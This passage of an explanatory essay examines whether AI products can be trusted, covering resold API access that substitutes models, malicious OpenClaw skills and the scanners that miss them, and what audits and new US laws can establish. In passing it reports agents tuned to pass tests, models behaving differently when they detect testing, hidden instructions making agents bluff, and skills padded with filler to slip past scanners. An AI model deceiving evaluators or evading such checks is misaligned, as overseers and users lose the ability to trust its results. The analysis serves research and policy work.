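Giving one agent a short personality description, such as cautious or aggressive, could change the outcome of the regulation game. Without assigned personalities, GPT-4o's agents mostly trusted and cooperated when enforcement costs were low and users could see the regulator's record. When one agent had a personality, most games ended with no adoption, unsafe AI and no enforcement.

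Letting sellers exchange messages had a similarly large effect in Lei and colleagues' market. The researchers used this channel to send messages about financial pressure, expecting them to encourage cheating. But when only ratings discouraged cheating, deceptive sales averaged between 7 and 10 per run if sellers could communicate, compared with 46 if they couldn't. This drop was larger than the one the stakes produced in the main experiment, and the paper doesn't explain it.

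Market outcomes under the same rules can also depend on which model the agents run on. In another *Agent Bazaar* simulation, five firms competed to sell the same product for a year. On average, 87% of firms went bankrupt when run on Gemini 3 Flash, 67% on GPT 5.4, and none on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Results from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, may therefore be a poor guide to the agents that companies sell in 2026.

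A provider could also use this sensitivity to make its agent bluff more or less. Arghal and colleagues point out that it could do so through instructions the user never sees.

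## What real markets with unreliable AI products show

A customer who pays for a particular AI model usually can't see which model answers her, which gives resellers a chance to cheat. OpenAI, Google and other developers sell access to their models through APIs, which let a customer's program send questions and receive answers. Because their prices deter some customers and they don't sell in every country, unofficial services resell access under the developers' model names. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an audit from the German research centre CISPA, tested whether customers of these "shadow APIs" get the models they pay for.

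### Resold access to AI models

Many researchers use these services. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences. Of the 92 that used a language model through an API, 21 used an unofficial service. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that used the same services. In all, they found 17 services and 187 papers that used them, 116 of which had passed peer review.

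Auditors tested eight models at each of three popular services, 24 endpoints in total. Language models have recognisable ways of answering, so the auditors asked each endpoint a set of questions and looked for the known model with the most similar answers. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) looked like the wrong model.

Of the 11, four resembled a larger or newer model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Six resembled a cheaper or less capable model, and one resembled a different version of the advertised model. All 11 are a problem for a researcher who names the model in a paper, but a company that only wants good answers might not mind the four that resembled larger or newer models.

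Some of the matches are also doubtful. In a trial on models of known identity, the method wrongly rejected 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. At two services, the method matched the endpoint sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but the endpoint scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved 3% of the same problems. A model of that size seems very unlikely to come so close to GPT-5, so these endpoints may have been running something else. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence of identity, not proof.

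Some endpoints also passed the identity test but performed far worse than the official version. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, yet through them it answered only about 37% of questions from a US medical licensing exam correctly, compared with 83.82% for the official version. On legal questions it scored 40 to 43 points lower. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model but cut the amount of reasoning it did before answering, which would save them money. The other two models tested on these questions came much closer to their official versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed at one service but lost 40 points on mathematics. At most 9 of the 24 endpoints therefore passed the identity test without losing 40 points or more on any test.

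Zhang and colleagues limit these results to the three services as they were between September and December 2025, and don't claim that the services meant to deceive anyone. Five of the eight models failed at one service, four at another and two at the third. Three services are too few to represent a market of at least 17, so the overall failure rate of 45.83% is only a rough guide to what a customer would find elsewhere.

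Across the 24 endpoints, price had no clear connection with the loss of accuracy, though a sample this small could easily miss one. One service charged the full official price for the GPT-5 endpoint that resembled GLM-4-9B. This fits Akerlof's assumption that buyers can't judge quality from the price, but it doesn't show that good services are leaving the market. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the auditors finished writing, and the audit doesn't establish whether they were better or worse than the rest.

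A researcher who picked one of the tested endpoints at random would have had a 13 in 24 chance of getting the named model, according to the identity test. By the break-even rule, using the endpoint unchecked makes sense only if her gain from the right model would be at least 85% of her loss from the wrong one. Her own loss could be small, because readers may never find out which model produced her results. Papers that used the most popular service had been cited more than 5,900 times, so much of the damage from a wrong model could fall on people who never chose the service.

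### Malicious add-ons for AI agents

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that became very popular in early 2026. Users extend it with "skills", packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tell the agent how to do a particular job. A skill has the same permissions as the agent, which may include access to the user's files, passwords and email. In February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish skills on ClawHub, the public marketplace, according to The Hacker News.

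*ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by the security company Koi, found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then on ClawHub. Most told the user to first install another program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. Koi stressed that the number had more than doubled, but the malicious share had fallen because the marketplace had grown faster.

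Other audits found far smaller shares. Snyk (2026), also a security company, examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second marketplace and confirmed that 76 were malicious. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, classified 49 of 2,556 skills as "likely malicious". *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) published the results of ClawHub's own automated review, which classified 206 of 67,453 skills as malicious at the end of May.

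| Audit | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 | 824 | 7.7% |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

One campaign accounted for 335 of the 341 malicious skills in Koi's first figure. Without it, Koi would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.2%. Snyk recorded daily uploads rising from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 in early February, so two audits a few days apart could easily have caught different parts of a campaign like this.

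The auditors also meant different things by "malicious". Snyk found at least one security flaw in 1,467 skills, including passwords that authors had left in by accident. Its headline calls all 1,467 "malicious payloads", although its own reviewers confirmed only 76. ClawHub's review gave a malicious verdict to a browser tool that openly offers to get past websites' defences against bots. That tool may harm the websites without harming the person who installs it. *ClawdPwned* similarly counts a skill that manipulates votes on Reddit. (Its summary also states that 92.4% of the malicious skills disclosed sensitive information, which isn't possible for any whole number of skills out of 49.)

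Security companies benefit when people worry about malicious skills. Koi's report introduces the company's own scanner and advertises its services, and Snyk's report promotes several Snyk products. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the antivirus company Bitdefender put the malicious share at about 17%. Koc and colleagues have the opposite interest, since they work for the foundation behind OpenClaw and for NVIDIA, which makes one of ClawHub's scanners. They warn readers not to treat their figures as an estimate of how common malicious skills are. These interests don't fully explain the reported figures, because Snyk's confirmed share is the same as the academic one.

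### What scanning changed

ClawHub first responded by letting users report skills and hiding any skill that more than three people had reported. It then added an automated review called ClawScan and scans by VirusTotal, which combines the results of about 70 antivirus programs. It also blocked downloads of skills flagged as malicious.

Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that people could download between February and May. One had a "Pass" from ClawHub in mid-May, although it used the same fake-installation trick as the February campaign. Another, which researchers had publicly described in March, padded its malicious instructions with 22 megabytes of filler because many scanners skip very large files. A third gave financial advice but sent users only to products that paid its author a commission, which a user might never notice. Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined, so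 these five cases don't show how often scanning missed threats.

Koi counted about 8% of skills as malicious in February, and ClawHub counted 0.3% in May. Scanning and takedowns probably explain some of the difference, since ClawHub removed or marked the skills from the early campaigns. But the two counts used different methods. The marketplace had also grown about sixfold, so the share could have fallen a good deal even without scanning.

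ClawHub's scanners often give different results. Koc and colleagues report that 82% of the skills flagged in May were flagged by only one scanner. Of the skills with a malicious verdict, VirusTotal flagged 73% and NVIDIA's SkillSpector flagged 7%. Koc and colleagues explain that VirusTotal looks for known malware in a skill's files, whereas SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions.

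*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers with software security experience examined 180 skills without seeing the scan results. They flagged any skill with a definite problem that someone ought to look into, a broader test than malice. Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent a pool of 276 skills. Their published rates imply that about 61% of the pool had no such problem, and the table shows how much a clean scan should raise that share.

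| Scan that the skill passed | Problem skills that pass | Sound skills that pass | Sound skills among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| VirusTotal | 75% | 85% | 64% |
| Static analysis (a search for risky patterns in code and text) | 78% | 95% | 66% |
| Language-model scanner | 39% | 81% | 77% |
| All three | 35% | 69% | 76% |

A clean result from VirusTotal should barely change a user's mind about problems of this broad kind, though it may be much more informative about known malware. Requiring clean results from all three scanners is no better than using the language-model scanner alone, and it excludes more of the sound skills. The pool contains only skills that hadn't changed since March, so rates may differ for newer skills.

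Many skills also carry warnings short of a malicious verdict. In May, ClawHub's review labeled 37.8% of skills suspicious, meaning that users should look more closely before trusting them. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) reports that up to 45.8% of skills receive a recommendation against installation under SkillSpector's own rules. The same scanner can give very different figures. VirusTotal flagged 36.20% of ClawHub's skills in *Context Matters* (2026) but 7.75% in the data from Koc and colleagues. Obeying every warning would rule out a large part of the marketplace, but users who got used to ignoring warnings might miss the few that mattered most.

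Neither Koc and colleagues nor Xiong and Zhang tested whether badges for trusted publishers help. ClawHub names an owner for 99.8% of skills, so having a named owner doesn't set a skill apart. Digital signatures could show that a skill came from its stated publisher, but they were still only a proposal in the system Koc and colleagues describe. Even a skill that does come from a well-known publisher may not be trustworthy. ClawHub's review called a skill by a known OpenClaw maintainer suspicious because it could take commands through Telegram without making this clear to users.

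### Did people stop using skills?

ClawHub kept growing after the February reports. It listed more than 10,700 skills on 16 February, 33,399 on 20 March and 65,175 on 22 June. New listings peaked in March and then fell sharply. Authors may have lost confidence in the marketplace, but work on OpenClaw itself also fell by more than half between May and June, so interest in the whole project may just have faded.

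Listings show which skills authors supply but not whether people use them. Skills on ClawHub had 62.3 million total downloads by 22 June, but Xiong and Zhang read the counters only once, so we can't tell from this total whether downloads fell after the February reports. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since someone may download a skill and never run it.

Adverse selection would be hard to see on ClawHub, because authors who share skills for free don't leave when prices fall. Good skills can stay listed long after careful users have stopped installing them.

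### Was it rational to install a skill unchecked?

Suppose a user picks a skill at random, a safe skill saves them $10 worth of work, and a malicious one always steals whatever it can reach. In Koi's first count, there were about 7.4 other skills for every malicious one, so installing an unchecked skill was worthwhile only if a malicious one could steal less than about $74. That limit rises to about $510 if 1.9% of skills were malicious, as Snyk and *ClawdPwned* found, and to about $3,260 on ClawHub's count in May.

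Someone who kept savings in a cryptocurrency wallet on the same computer could easily have lost more than $3,260, so by any of these counts she shouldn't have installed a random skill. But someone who ran OpenClaw on a spare computer with no accounts on it might have lost only an hour reinstalling the software, so installing skills unchecked was reasonable for him even in early February. If malicious skills steal successfully only a quarter of the time, all the limits are four times higher.

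But people don't choose skills at random, and attackers take advantage of this. Of the malicious skills that Koi found, 111 were cryptocurrency tools and 29 had names that someone might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own software. People with cryptocurrency were therefore especially likely to come across malicious skills. The calculation also treats every non-malicious skill as safe, although many had serious flaws.

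The risk also grows with each skill installed. If 1.9% of skills are malicious, someone who installs ten at random has about an 18% chance of getting at least one malicious skill.

### When certified sellers are worse

Certificates for AI products are too new to have a long track record, but websites have displayed trust seals for decades. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* compared sites that had such a seal with sites that didn't. In his data on more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others (*Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*). The difference remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites.

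Most of the certified sites were still fine, but the seal should have made visitors more careful. The odds that a site without the seal was fine were 39 to 1, which justified risking up to $39 to gain $1. For a site with the seal, the odds were only about 17.5 to 1.

Edelman argues that TRUSTe issued seals without much verification, which attracted sites that wanted to look better than they were. Suppose 2.5% of sites are bad, and 24% of the bad sites but only 10% of the good ones apply for a seal. About 5.8% of applicants are then bad. If the certifier rejects 12% of applicants regardless of quality, that share stays the same among certified sites. Bad applicants would have to pass less than 42% as often as good ones for a certified site to be less likely to be bad than an average site. A mediocre check can therefore do harm if bad sellers are much more likely to apply than good ones.

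TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Its standards concerned privacy, so a site could meet them and be untrustworthy in other ways. Edelman disclosed that he advised SiteAdvisor, the company whose safety ratings he used. The seal was still a bad sign for visitors, but his comparison doesn't show that getting one made any site worse.

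Sellers of AI products have similar reasons to seek badges that are easy to get. Zhang and colleagues saw several resellers display "model verification passed" on their pricing pages, and Koi found malicious skills that claimed to scan other skills for security problems.

A badge's effect on a seller's sales also depends on how many competitors have one. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2015), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, compared nearly identical listings on eBay's British site. The "top rated seller" badge increased demand more in categories where few other sellers had it. To see why this might happen, suppose ten sellers compete, half the buyers insist on a badge and the rest choose at random. A seller with the only badge gets 55% of sales. If five sellers have badges, each of them gets 15%, and if all ten do, each gets 10%, the same as with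 no badges. The last few sellers still have a strong reason to get a badge, because without it they would get only 5%.

The eBay result shows how buyers respond to a badge, which can increase sales without being accurate. It does suggest that once most competitors have an AI certificate, having one will be worth less to a developer than early results indicate.

### What continued use can't show

People kept using resold models and OpenClaw skills, but most of them probably didn't know how many were bad. The researchers in the CISPA audit had chosen their services before anyone published a failure rate. Someone who followed the news about ClawHub in February could have read that 2%, 12% or 17% of skills were malicious, depending on the source. These users' behaviour is therefore not evidence of how people respond when they know what share of products is trustworthy.

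Even a user who knew the share might have had good reasons to continue. If a researcher can't buy official access in her country, her alternative to a possibly fake GPT-5 may be a weaker model or no study at all. Someone who tries a skill on a spare computer takes little risk, but download counts don't distinguish this person from someone who installs it without thinking on a computer that holds their bank details.

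Careful checking is just as hard to observe, because a skill is mostly written instructions, which people can read before installing it without leaving a trace on the site. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment. Hardly anyone may have reviewed those skills, or people may have read them without leaving feedback. ClawHub could learn more by showing a scanner's warning to a random half of visitors and comparing what the two groups install.

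## What current checks can establish about an AI system

When a virus scanner clears a ClawHub skill, it has checked the skill's files only for certain faults. Checks on whole AI systems are just as specific. A pass may show which model is running, how a company built and managed it, or how it behaved in a test. People can easily mistake any of these for proof that the system is safe.

| What the check covers | What a genuine pass shows | What could still go wrong |
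|---|---|---|
| Identity | The model that answers is the one the provider named | That model may be unsafe |
| Process | The company follows certain procedures | Good procedures can still produce an unsafe system |
| Behaviour | The system did well on the test's cases | The user's case may differ from all of them |

### Which model is running

A developer can compute a short code from the file that holds a model's parameters and sign the code cryptographically. Changing a single parameter changes the code, and nobody can practically forge the signature without the developer's secret key. But someone who buys access over the internet never receives the file, so they can't compute its code. With trusted hardware, a protected part of the server can record which software and model it has loaded and sign the record. The user's own program then compares the record with the code that the developer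 published.

This would expose the outright model substitutions that Zhang and colleagues suspected in resold access. It might not expose a service that ran the right model with less reasoning, unless the signed record also covered the settings. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and the messages it reads. A provider can sign the instructions in advance, but it can't do the same for messages that arrive later, such as a stranger's email containing a forged payment confirmation.

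### How a company built and managed it

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, requires an organisation to manage its AI work by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks, keeping records and correcting problems. Auditors certify the organisation's management system, not its products, so two agents from the same certified company could differ greatly in safety. Cihon and colleagues surveyed AI certification in 2021 and found schemes for systems, individuals and organisations, but none for management processes.

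Process certificates go out of date slowly. Cihon and colleagues recommend basing certification on lasting criteria, such as ethics training for developers, because technical criteria need constant revision. Even an accurate certificate can be based on the wrong criterion. For example, a rule that developers must use a particular dataset with good demographic diversity could keep them from improving their systems once a better dataset appeared.

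Cihon and colleagues advise certifiers to keep certificates accurate by assessing companies continuously and using independent assessors who collect their own evidence. An assessor who reads only the applicant's documents is easy to mislead. Better assessors don't help when the criteria are wrong. For example, an auditor could correctly confirm that the developer of an agent that sells bicycles keeps a register of fraud risks, with forged payments listed at the top, while the agent continues to accept forged payments.

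### How it behaved under test

Outside evaluators can also give the agent tasks and watch what it does. Suppose it completes 300 test sales without giving a bicycle away. An agent that failed in 1% of such sales would have a 5% chance of doing this, so the evaluators can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. That is just about enough for a seller who could gain 10 or lose 990 on each sale. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 test sales without a failure.

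The calculation assumes that real sales resemble the test sales. Testers can vary the 300 test sales widely, but they can't include a trick that nobody has thought of yet, and repeating the tests wouldn't show how the system would handle one. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so a good result may not hold in real use, even when real sales resemble the test sales.

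The checks are more useful together. An identity check can confirm that the agent in use is the one that passed the test, and a process audit can show whether the company would notice and fix a new kind of failure. Even with both checks, nobody has observed the agent under the new conditions.

### Better scores without less harm

A company can improve its score on a safety test while doing as much harm as before. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) examines how this could happen on platforms that recommend posts and videos. In the paper, an auditor uses software that scores each post from 0 to 1 for how harmful it looks, and approves a platform if the average score of what it recommends is low enough. The software may give different scores to two posts with the same meaning, so the platform can pass by choosing the wording that scores lower.

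In the paper's invented catalogue of posts, the highest permitted score is 0.20 and one reworded harmful post scores 0.10, so a platform could recommend only that post and still pass.

Burnat and Davidson propose giving every version of a post the highest score that any version of it receives. Let M be the platform's average score after this change, and α the lowest score that any kind of harmful post can now have. The harmful share of recommendations, H, then satisfies

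H ≤ M/α + η,

where η allows for mistakes in grouping and labelling the posts. In the catalogue α is 0.85, so if there are no such mistakes, a platform that passes can devote at most 0.20/0.85, or 24%, of its recommendations to harmful posts. Burnat and Davidson prove that the bound holds whatever mixture the platform recommends. But it covers only the rewordings that the auditor listed in advance, and they tested it on synthetic data, so the result doesn't show how well it would work on a real platform.

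A tester of bicycle agents could apply the idea by writing the same forged confirmation in ten ways and failing any agent that accepts one or more. Suppose each version wrongly fails 5% of safe agents and catches 40% of unsafe ones, and the results are independent. About 60% of safe agents and 0.6% of unsafe ones would then pass all ten. A seller with 40 to lose could reasonably deal with an agent that passed even if only 4% of the original pool were trustworthy. In practice the results would not be independent. An agent trained on all ten versions could pass every time and still accept an eleventh.

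### How often do bad systems pass?

Measuring a check's false-pass rate requires running it on systems already known to be bad. This is feasible for narrow checks, such as Zhang and colleagues' identity test or ClawHub's scanners. A certificate for good management doesn't come with a false-pass rate. Audits under the new state laws haven't started, so they have no record.

Measuring how often a check passes untrustworthy systems also requires many test cases. If a certifier tried its check on 30 untrustworthy systems and none passed, the false-pass rate could still be about 10%. The certifier would need to test about 300 such systems, with no false passes, to show that the rate was below 1%. There may never be that many of the most powerful models to test. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* estimates that the Illinois law, which covers the largest developers,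 currently applies to only a handful of companies. Researchers can build faulty systems on purpose, but a check that catches deliberate faults may miss those that developers produce by accident.

### Why the worst systems may pass most often

The earlier formula for an imperfect check used a single false-pass rate for all untrustworthy systems, but the rate is probably higher for dishonest developers' systems than for careless developers' systems. A careless developer's agent may well fail a test for the same reason that it fails its users, while a developer who intends to cheat people has a strong incentive to study the test first.

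With the earlier check, which 20% of untrustworthy agents pass, a seller with 40 to lose needs about 46% of the pool to be trustworthy. Suppose developers have tuned half of the untrustworthy agents to pass every time, while the other half still pass 20% of the time. Untrustworthy agents then pass 60% of the time overall, and the seller needs 72% of the pool to be trustworthy.

The tuned agents may also do more damage. Suppose she loses 60 from each tuned agent and 20 from each careless one, so that the average loss over all untrustworthy agents is still 40. Most of the untrustworthy agents that pass are the more damaging tuned ones, so she needs 77% of the pool to be trustworthy.

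| Untrustworthy agents that pass | Loss from each | Trustworthy share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of every kind | 40 | 46% |
| All tuned agents, 20% of careless ones | 40 | 72% |
| All tuned agents, 20% of careless ones | 60 if tuned, 20 if careless | 77% |
| All (no check) | 40 | 80% |

Even a correctly measured false-pass rate can therefore be misleading. If 40% of the tuned agents pass and none of the careless ones do, the overall rate is still 20%. But if a tuned agent causes a loss of 60 and a careless one a loss of 20, the seller needs a trustworthy share of 56% instead of 46%. Burnat and Davidson warn of a similar problem with η. The average rate of labelling errors is not a safe allowance, because the platform can concentrate its recommendations on the few posts the auditor mislabelled.

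How often harmful systems fail these checks depends on whether the traits that make them harmful also help them pass. Some of the most dangerous systems are also the most error-prone, and those would fail more often. Surprise test cases would help the tester because they give a dishonest developer less to prepare for.

### When the system changes after the check

In KERO's *California creates independent AI auditors*, Milad Pira, an assistant professor at California State University, Bakersfield, compares an AI audit to a medical check-up. An audit can assess how a system performs now but can't guarantee how it will behave later, so he suggests repeating it every six months to a year.

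That may be too slow for software that changes every month. Suppose 60% of the agents in a pool are trustworthy and the seller uses only those that passed the original check, so about 88% of those she can use are trustworthy. If updates make 2% of the trustworthy agents unsafe each month and never repair an unsafe one, then after five months the trustworthy share is below the 80% she needs.

A certificate could instead apply to one exact version, and an identity check could warn the user's program when that version changed. But every update would end the certificate, including one that fixed a security hole, and developers might delay repairs to avoid paying for a new test. Somebody has to decide which changes are large enough to require one. In Illinois, large developers will have to publish a new report when they substantially modify a model, but they describe in their own safety frameworks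 how they decide whether a change is substantial.

### Who checks, and what users can see

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, goes furthest among the US laws. It applies in full to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

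The auditor checks whether the developer has met its reporting duties and followed its own safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, but the developer chooses its own risk thresholds, and the Act doesn't require the auditor to test any model. A developer that breaks one of its strict rules could therefore get a worse report than one that follows lenient rules. The Act also concerns catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Smaller losses, such as those from an agent giving away thousands of bicycles, fall far below that threshold.

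The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and security details but must describe, as far as it safely can, the kind of information it removed. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments in a machine-readable format. A comparison website could collect these summaries for people who would never look for them.

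Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. A developer's first violation can cost it at most $1 million, and any later one at most $3 million (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). If the state detected one violation in five, the expected penalty for a later violation would be at most $600,000, which would deter a developer only from violations that saved it less than that. Companies of this size may care more about the embarrassment of a bad published report.

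In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, the state will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Under AB 1405, auditors who check compliance with state law must join a public register from 2029, and their reports must describe the limitations of each audit. An executive order moved much of the preparation up to 2027, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains.

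Neither law requires developers to have an audit. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state does not recommend or endorse any AI system. A developer sued for harm can point to an audit, which is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Users will be able to look up an auditor, but they can see its findings about a particular system only if someone publishes them. Another new law, SB 1119, does require operators of companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

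California may go further. In November, a state report recommended independent safety testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, against standards set by the state (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings, whereas Illinois entitles its officials only to the redacted report. The proposals need new legislation to become binding (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

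The panel behind the report also suggested that officials might assign auditors to developers. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation organisation METR, had told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies to get more work. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports both the suggestion and his testimony. Both states have rules against paying for a particular result, but these don't remove this pressure.

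Outside these states, users have less evidence to rely on. In the European Union, developers of most high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will assess their own compliance. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In Washington, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that provides for internal controls and an outside auditor, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Earlier that month, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

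| Arrangement | Who checks | What users can see | Would it help the bicycle seller choose an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | An auditor whom the developer hires | A summary and a redacted report | Barely, since the audit concerns catastrophic risks |
| California's laws of 2026 | Registered or designated auditors, if the developer wants an audit | A register of auditors | She could rule out an unregistered auditor |
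| EU high-risk duties, from late 2027 | Usually the developer | A CE mark on systems that comply | No, since a selling agent would not normally count as high-risk |
| White House accord | An outside auditor | Nothing guaranteed | No |
| Developers' pledges | Evaluators inside the company | Nothing guaranteed | Only if the evaluators publish findings about her kind of task |

### Whether to certify now

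Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the sponsor of AB 1405, argued, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Even a limited outside check can catch a developer that ignores its own rules. Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls testing and auditing foundational safeguards that later rules can build on (Shaw Local, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, 2026).

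The industry group TechNet objected that auditors under an Illinois bill would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting companies could already do the work. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports both views. Didech's reply doesn't answer the objection, because two competent auditors could still reach opposite conclusions about the same developer if neither had a standard to apply. A coalition of start-ups also complained about the cost, though the audit requirement exempts any company with revenue of $500 million or less.

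Users may also trust an agent that passes a check more than the result justifies. Suppose 60 of 100 agents are trustworthy, and a check passes 95% of those 60. Users think the check passes 20% of the untrustworthy agents, but it actually passes 60%. The table shows the total gain if each agent that passes has one user, who gains 10 if the agent is trustworthy.

| Loss from an untrustworthy agent | Best result without the check | Result users expect | Actual result |
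|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 490 | 330 |
| 40 | 0 | 250 | −390 |

The weak certificate still helps people with little at stake. Those who could lose 40 would have stayed away without it, but now they lose heavily because they misjudge the error rate. If they knew the true rate, they would still stay away and lose nothing. This mistake seems likely, because people in the British experiment trusted a label whose strictness they couldn't judge.

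A narrower certificate would be harder to misread. It might state that one version of an agent rejected 297 of 300 forged confirmations in June, and that nobody tested it on stolen cheques. The German experiment suggests that a certificate stating its limits may add little trust, so developers might not display one voluntarily, and a legislature might have to require it.

The case for starting audits now is strongest when the readers are regulators, insurers and large buyers, who can study a full report and ask what it left out. It is much weaker for a simple seal aimed at the public. Early audits could also supply the missing error rates, if someone recorded how often systems that passed went on to cause harm. Illinois will collect reports of serious incidents from developers, but it will keep them confidential and publish only anonymous totals each year, so outsiders will struggle to find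 out whether developers with clean audits had fewer incidents.
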